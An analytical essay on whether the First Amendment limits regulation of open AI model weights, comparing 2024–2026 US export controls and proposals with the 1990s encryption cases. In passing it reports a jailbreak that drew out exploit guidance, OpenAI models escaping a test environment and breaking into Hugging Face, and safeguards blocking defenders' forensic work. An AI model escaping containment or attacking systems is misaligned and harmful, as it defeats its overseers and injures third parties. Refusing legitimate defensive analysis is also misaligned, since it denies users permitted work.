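Licensing schemes can be lawful if they have the right safeguards. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court held that the censor must bear the burden of proof and, within a short fixed period, either issue the licence or go to court, where the exhibitor must be able to get a prompt decision. Other cases require clear standards, which the encryption rules lacked. Mark and Scher believe a licensing law for AI models could meet these requirements. They add that the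 safeguards are unnecessary if the scheme is content-neutral, citing a 2002 case about permits for events in Chicago's parks. That goes slightly too far, because the Court in that case still required adequate standards and effective review by a judge.

The deadline would be difficult to meet. A censor can watch a film in two hours, but testing a model for dangerous capabilities can take much longer. If the agency ran out of time, *Freedman* would require it to go to court or let the developer publish. Mark and Scher warn that government procedures may already be too slow for AI. The institute that supervised their work describes the analysis, on its page for Mark (2025), *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, as a starting point in an area outside the supervising team's expertise.

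In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing regime should include First Amendment protections anyway. Mark and Scher similarly advise lawmakers to assume a high level of protection. This is sensible, since a court could otherwise strike down the whole scheme years later. But under such protections, officials who must prove danger quickly will sometimes have to let a dangerous model through.

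### A rule against catastrophic capabilities

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have restricted some open releases without banning all of them. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein analyzed the bill before the veto. It would have covered models trained with very large amounts of computing power and models with equivalent capabilities. Developers would have had to either certify that they had reasonably excluded certain extreme dangers, such as a model helping someone create a biological weapon capable of mass casualties, or take precautions against misuse. Developers probably can't enforce such precautions on weights they have published, so in practice they could have openly released only the models they could certify.

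If weights are not covered, a rule like this would easily survive. If they are covered and intermediate scrutiny applies, it would still have a good chance. The three authors argue that the rule restricts weights because of what they enable. They also argue that preventing mass casualties is plainly an important interest, since the Supreme Court has accepted interests as modest as preserving access to broadcast television. They compare the rule to a ban on fires in a dry year, which is lawful even though it temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies.

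Strict scrutiny would be a closer question. Preventing a biological attack is clearly a compelling interest, so the dispute would be about tailoring. If a developer showed that its model provides no information about pathogens that people couldn't find in a library, the state would struggle to explain why the rule applied. The standard of proof could also be a problem, because if no available test can exclude a dangerous capability, a rule that looks narrow becomes a ban on all large open models. Salib and his co-authors accept that California could not deliberately set standards that nobody could meet, but they don't think a rule is unconstitutional merely because some models fail it.

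Whether the rule is a prior restraint would depend on who approves the certificate. If developers certify their own models and face penalties for certifying falsely, the rule is not a licensing scheme. If they must wait for an official to accept the certificate, it works like one, and making developers prove safety would conflict with *Freedman*, which puts the burden of proof on the government. A court would probably allow that requirement only if it found that the rule was content-neutral or that the First Amendment did not cover weights.

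### A ban on downloading Chinese weights

Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) compared talk in Washington of banning Chinese models to the campaign against TikTok. If Congress made it illegal for Americans to download weights from Chinese developers, a Chinese company operating abroad would have no First Amendment rights to assert, but Americans who want its model might.

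The challengers' best precedent is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). A federal law told the Post Office to hold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont, who wanted an issue of the *Peking Review*, sued, and the Supreme Court ruled that the requirement violated his First Amendment rights as a reader. A complete ban is a much heavier burden than returning a card. If Congress justified the ban by pointing to Chinese models' propaganda, or to their refusal to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests, *Lamont* would be a serious obstacle. But people can't read a weights file as Lamont could read his magazine, so the challengers would have to rely on their right to use the model and receive its outputs, which no appeals court had recognized in *Garcia*.

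The government would rely on *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law banning the app unless its Chinese parent company sold it. The Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny, and accepted the government's concern that China could collect data on 170 million American users. That concern was enough to uphold the law, so the Court did not need to accept the government's other concern, that China might manipulate what users saw. Barthold thinks the decision was a mistake, but lower courts have to follow it.

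The data argument does not apply well to weights. People who use a Chinese company's chatbot have to send data to China, but they can run a Chinese model on their own computers without sending anything there. *TikTok* therefore gives the government a better case for restricting the chatbot than for restricting downloads of the model, even though a published model is much harder to control.

To defend a download ban, the government would need a reason unrelated to the models' opinions. It might argue that the models contain hidden weaknesses, such as writing insecure code in certain circumstances. Courts often defer to the government on national security, and evidence of such a flaw could satisfy intermediate scrutiny. The government would still have to explain why it banned every Chinese model, including those that had passed security tests, and why keeping them out of sensitive systems would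 not be enough. TikTok's owner could avoid the ban by selling the app, but this law would offer no equivalent. A rule that only barred federal agencies from using Chinese models would be much easier to defend, because the government would be choosing its own software and everyone else could still download the models.

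## The crypto-wars comparison in the politics of open weights

Some supporters of open weights cite court rulings from the encryption fight to argue that weights are speech. Others describe the fight as one in which the government tried to stop useful software from spreading, failed and gave up. This second argument is about policy, so it would still be available if courts ruled that weights are not speech.

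### The comments of 2024

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order directing the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the Commerce Department, to study open weights. NTIA asked for public comments, and in March 2024 several groups cited the 1990s crypto wars in theirs.

Chilson and Whitehair (2024), in *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration*, drew the comparison most directly. They wrote for the Abundance Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technologies, and thought NTIA's questions resembled the worries behind the "Crypto Wars". They likened weights to object code, because both carry information to a computer, and quoted Patel's 1996 remark that the First Amendment protects the music on a player-piano roll even though the roll is wholly functional. They concluded that people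 have a protected interest in publishing weights, and that the government should punish harmful uses instead of restricting models. But Patel's view of object code does not bind other judges, and Fletcher declined to adopt it on appeal.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, was more careful. CDT (2024) cited the same cases but conceded that weights are not code and that people cannot read them, which "may prove to be an important distinction". It suggested that weights might be more expressive than encryption software, because anyone who "reads" them with the right program can obtain a huge range of text and images. That argument depends on whether a model's outputs are speech, which is unsettled. CDT also overstated one precedent, telling NTIA that the Sixth Circuit had found the government's case for the encryption controls inadequate, when Martin had left that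 question to the lower court. Its conclusion was more modest. It expected judges to treat a licence requirement as a prior restraint, and it asked NTIA to recommend rules that could survive review.

CDT and Mozilla also led a joint letter, reproduced in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter*, warning that broad export controls on weights could do serious damage and might be impractical. The Center for Data Innovation (2024) drew only a policy lesson from encryption, arguing that restrictions on open models would fail to reduce the risks and would make the United States less competitive.

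In July 2024, NTIA's *Policy Approaches* listed export controls, licensing and bans on wide distribution among the government's options. According to DailyAI's *US Dept. of Commerce policy endorses 'open' AI models*, the agency recommended monitoring the risks but advised against restricting open weights for the time being, because it judged that the benefits outweighed the risks.

### The exemption for published weights

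On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Besides limiting exports of AI chips, the rule created a new control on weights, but only for "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models".

Published weights were exempt from the rule, and they also determined which closed weights it covered. As National Law Review explains, the rule did not control any model trained with less computation than the most advanced published one. Each larger open release would therefore exempt more closed models. If the best open model had taken 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train, for example, a company could export a closed model that had taken 3 × 10²⁶ without a licence under this rule. A closed model built on top of the open weights would be controlled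 only if the extra training exceeded a quarter of the open model's total, in this case 10²⁶ operations.

The exemption came from a general principle that the export regulations do not cover technology that somebody has already published. BIS had said the same about cybersecurity software in 2021. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes this principle as putting First Amendment values of free access to information into the regulations. The exemption therefore owes something to free speech, but developers qualified by making their weights public and did not have to show that the weights expressed anything. In 1996 the Commerce Department had refused this same exemption to encryption software. Open-weight developers thus began with much of what Bernstein had sued to get, but under a regulation that officials could rewrite.

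In May 2025 the Trump administration rescinded the Diffusion Rule, including its control on closed weights, saying the rule had "stifled American innovation".

### The order on Fable and Mythos

A year later the Commerce Department restricted two closed models by another route. On 12 June 2026 it told Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting either of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, or making them available to any foreign person anywhere. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented and notes that it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government did not explain its concern publicly. According to the law firm Steptoe, the order rested on a jailbreak (a way around a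 model's safeguards) that got the model to point out security flaws in code and, in one case, show how to exploit one.

Accounts of the order's legal basis differ. EFF attributed the controls to an executive order, but the letter Bloomberg published on 16 June was an "is informed" notice, which BIS uses to tell a single company it needs a licence. As Harvard Law Review reads it, the letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including China and Russia, although the order applied to foreigners from every country. It also cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

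The essay doubts that either provision reaches a hosted model. Users get answers but never receive the weights, and BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. The government could reply that rivals copy models through distillation, by training a new model on an existing model's answers. The essay answers that engineers can also work backwards from object code to source code, yet the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

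That argument depended on the weights staying on Anthropic's servers. The essay accepts that handing them to a foreigner probably would be a release. If Anthropic had published them for everyone, however, the exemption for published technology would have applied. The order therefore tested whether the government could cut off access to a service, and it is poor evidence of what would happen if it tried to stop a developer from publishing.

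EFF nevertheless responded to it under the heading "Decades Later, Code Is Still Speech". It argued that free expression requires access to tools like language models, and that export controls are especially suspect when officials impose them without clear and fair standards. The complaint about standards has a precedent in Fletcher's objection to unlimited official discretion. The rest of the comparison fits less closely, because Bernstein wanted to publish his own work, whereas Anthropic did not challenge the order in court and its customers wanted to keep using a product. EFF also acknowledged that the cybersecurity risks of advanced AI might justify limited regulation.

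EFF suspected that the order was further punishment for Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had illegally penalized the company for criticizing it (Huamani 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). The following month, a divided appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon in a parallel case (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Lin's ruling protects a company's right to criticize the government, regardless of what the company makes.

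The lawsuit against the June order came from Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that builds software for lawyers on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion sued on 23 June and asked the court to set the order aside. Legion argued that the order exceeded both the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The second statute, which presidents use for sanctions, contains an exception, the Berman Amendment, that bars controls on "informational materials". Legion claimed that it covered the model.

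The claim is interesting for open weights because it depends on interpreting a statute, so nobody has to win a constitutional argument first. It suited Legion's own case badly because the Commerce Department's letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act, which has no such exception. The claim could matter more if the government used sanctions to restrict open weights. A file that a developer has already published looks more like informational material than an answer that a server has yet to generate.

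The dispute ended without a decision on any of this. On 26 June the government let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos again, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5*. Four days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls, citing BIS's evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted, Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic had agreed to look for security flaws, coordinate future launches with the government and report malicious use. There is no public report of a ruling on Legion's claims, and the order it challenged ended a week after it sued. The government had also changed the rules while Karn's and Bernstein's cases were on appeal.

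### Chinese models and the letter of 24 July

In July attention turned to models that anyone could download. Two Chinese companies had brought out strong new ones, Z.ai's GLM 5.2 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot promised for 27 July. Uren (2026) reports in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, responded by accusing Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were an option.

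American companies objected, but they made little use of free-speech arguments. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter dated 24 July and signed by Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and others, never mentions the First Amendment, censorship or expression. It argues that open weights make AI cheaper, strengthen competition, let customers control their own data and help defenders against hackers. Its historical model is the open-source software movement of the 1980s. It acknowledges that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace.

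An essay for the Atlantic Council, a foreign-policy think tank, did recall the encryption controls. It described a cycle in which US policymakers notice a misuse, treat the technology itself as the threat and turn to a ban too early. It argued that regulators should pursue "conduct, not code", for example by prosecuting companies that use fraudulent accounts to distill American models. This too is policy advice, which Congress is free to reject.

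After the June order, Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser who was OpenAI's head of strategic futures by July, wrote that the most important legal questions in AI all concerned the First Amendment. He asked who could bring suits to show that creating, distributing and using frontier AI is protected expression, but he wanted them to "move beyond 'code is speech' copium" ("copium" is slang for a comforting delusion). He thought the fact that the technology is a language model should count for much more. That fits the law better than the slogan does, since the best claims to protection come from what people use a model to say and read. He accepted that winning would prevent some useful regulation, and he prefers to regulate AI companies instead of their models.

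Ball's position is not a defense of open weights. A right to use a language model could protect the customers of a paid service as well as people who download weights. In July he suggested that open models would lead to "full AI communism", because giving away the product undermines the companies that pay to develop it. Ball, a leading advocate of First Amendment suits, was thus attacking open models in 2026, while the companies defending them did not mention speech.

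Zvi doubts that such suits would achieve what their supporters want. He expects that if courts stopped the government from controlling how people use language models, it would restrict who can obtain them or stop companies from training them.

### The best case for the comparison

The crypto-wars comparison fits best on foreign competition. Like the algorithms on Karn's disk, capable open models are already available overseas, so an American rule against publishing weights would leave the world free to download Chinese ones. *America Should Out-Open China*, by the cryptocurrency advocacy group Coin Center, adds that foreign companies learned from the June order how suddenly Washington can take away an American hosted model. But foreign availability weakens the case only for restricting abilities that foreign open models already have. Uren cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute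 that leading open models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months. A rule limited to models stronger than any open model yet published would still withhold abilities that aren't openly available, much as the Diffusion Rule's moving threshold did.

Open weights also spread as irreversibly as encryption code. The French company Mistral released one model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central host, as NTIA notes. A ban after release would mostly bind people who obey the law. But the largest models are less portable than Snuffle. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even at half a byte each, its weights would take up 1.4 terabytes, far more than a home computer can hold in memory. Khawam argues that export controls can still work after publication if they target the right chokepoints, and the machines needed to run such a model are an obvious candidate.

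Coin Center's most original argument draws on the Clipper chip, which would have weakened only the people who cooperated, because criminals and hostile states were never going to choose encryption that the US government could open. It sees the same problem in a July 2026 incident, when OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the evidence consisted of real attack commands. It then ran the open model GLM 5.2 on its own computers, which let it work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days and keep its stolen credentials private.

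This is good evidence that safeguards can hamper defenders. But the safeguards did not give the government access to anything, as Clipper would have, and a developer could solve the problem by giving vetted defenders a less restricted model. Hugging Face's experience is a better argument for keeping capable open models available than for publishing every new one immediately.

### The best case against it

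Zvi argues that defenders need better tools before attackers get them, so that they can fix flaws before anyone exploits them, and that open release at best gives both sides the same tools at the same time. A lag of several months between closed and open models gives defenders some time to make those fixes. Encryption raised this problem much less because it mainly protects the person using it. Criminals can use it to hide their messages, but not to write malware.

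The evidence of danger has also grown since the comments to NTIA. In 2024 CDT could fairly say that there was little evidence of AI being used in powerful cyberattacks. The models that broke into Hugging Face were closed, and OpenAI had turned off their safeguards for the test. But Uren expects open models to have similar abilities soon, and he cites research showing that people can quickly remove an open model's safeguards.

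The harm also falls on different people. In the 1990s the government mainly complained that its own agencies would lose intelligence, although crimes hidden by encryption had victims too. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, lists scams, non-consensual deepfakes and hacking among the risks of open models, and most of the victims will have had no say in publishing the models. Coin Center replies that the law should punish the bad conduct itself. That works when investigators can find the culprit, but CSET notes that misuse of open models is hard to track, and punishment after a catastrophic attack would come too late.

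Frontier models also cost far more to make than Snuffle did. One graduate student could write Snuffle, so the government could not hope to watch everyone capable of writing something similar. Only a few organizations can afford to build a frontier model. That makes a rule on first publication easier to enforce, and it means that an adversary who downloads the weights gets an ability that would have been very expensive to build. When Ball brought up the cost of frontier AI, Coin Center answered that the internet also needed huge investments and still ran on open software. This is a fair reply to the worry about who will pay for the next model, but it doesn't address how few developers a government would have to regulate.

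### Whether courts or commerce ended the controls

Chilson and Whitehair credit both the lawsuits and the availability of strong encryption abroad with loosening export controls. The November 1996 presidential order they cite left more of the controls in place than they imply, because the Commerce Department kept requiring licences for three more years. No judgment forced the department to relax its rules in January 2000, but the government might have lost the rehearing it faced in Bernstein's case, and relaxing the rules let it avoid a decision on them. American software companies also wanted to sell strong encryption abroad, where foreign rivals already offered it. It is unclear from the timing whether the legal or the commercial pressure was stronger.

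Today's developers have a weaker case in court than Bernstein did, because nobody reads weights as cryptographers read source code, but they have much stronger commercial support. Many of the largest American technology companies signed the July letter, and the June order lasted 18 days before the government and Anthropic settled it between themselves. However, companies support open weights because it suits their business, and a firm that starts to earn more from closed models may stop. A constitutional right would not depend on companies' interests, so supporters of open weights have good reason to keep bringing First Amendment claims, even though commercial support currently helps them more.
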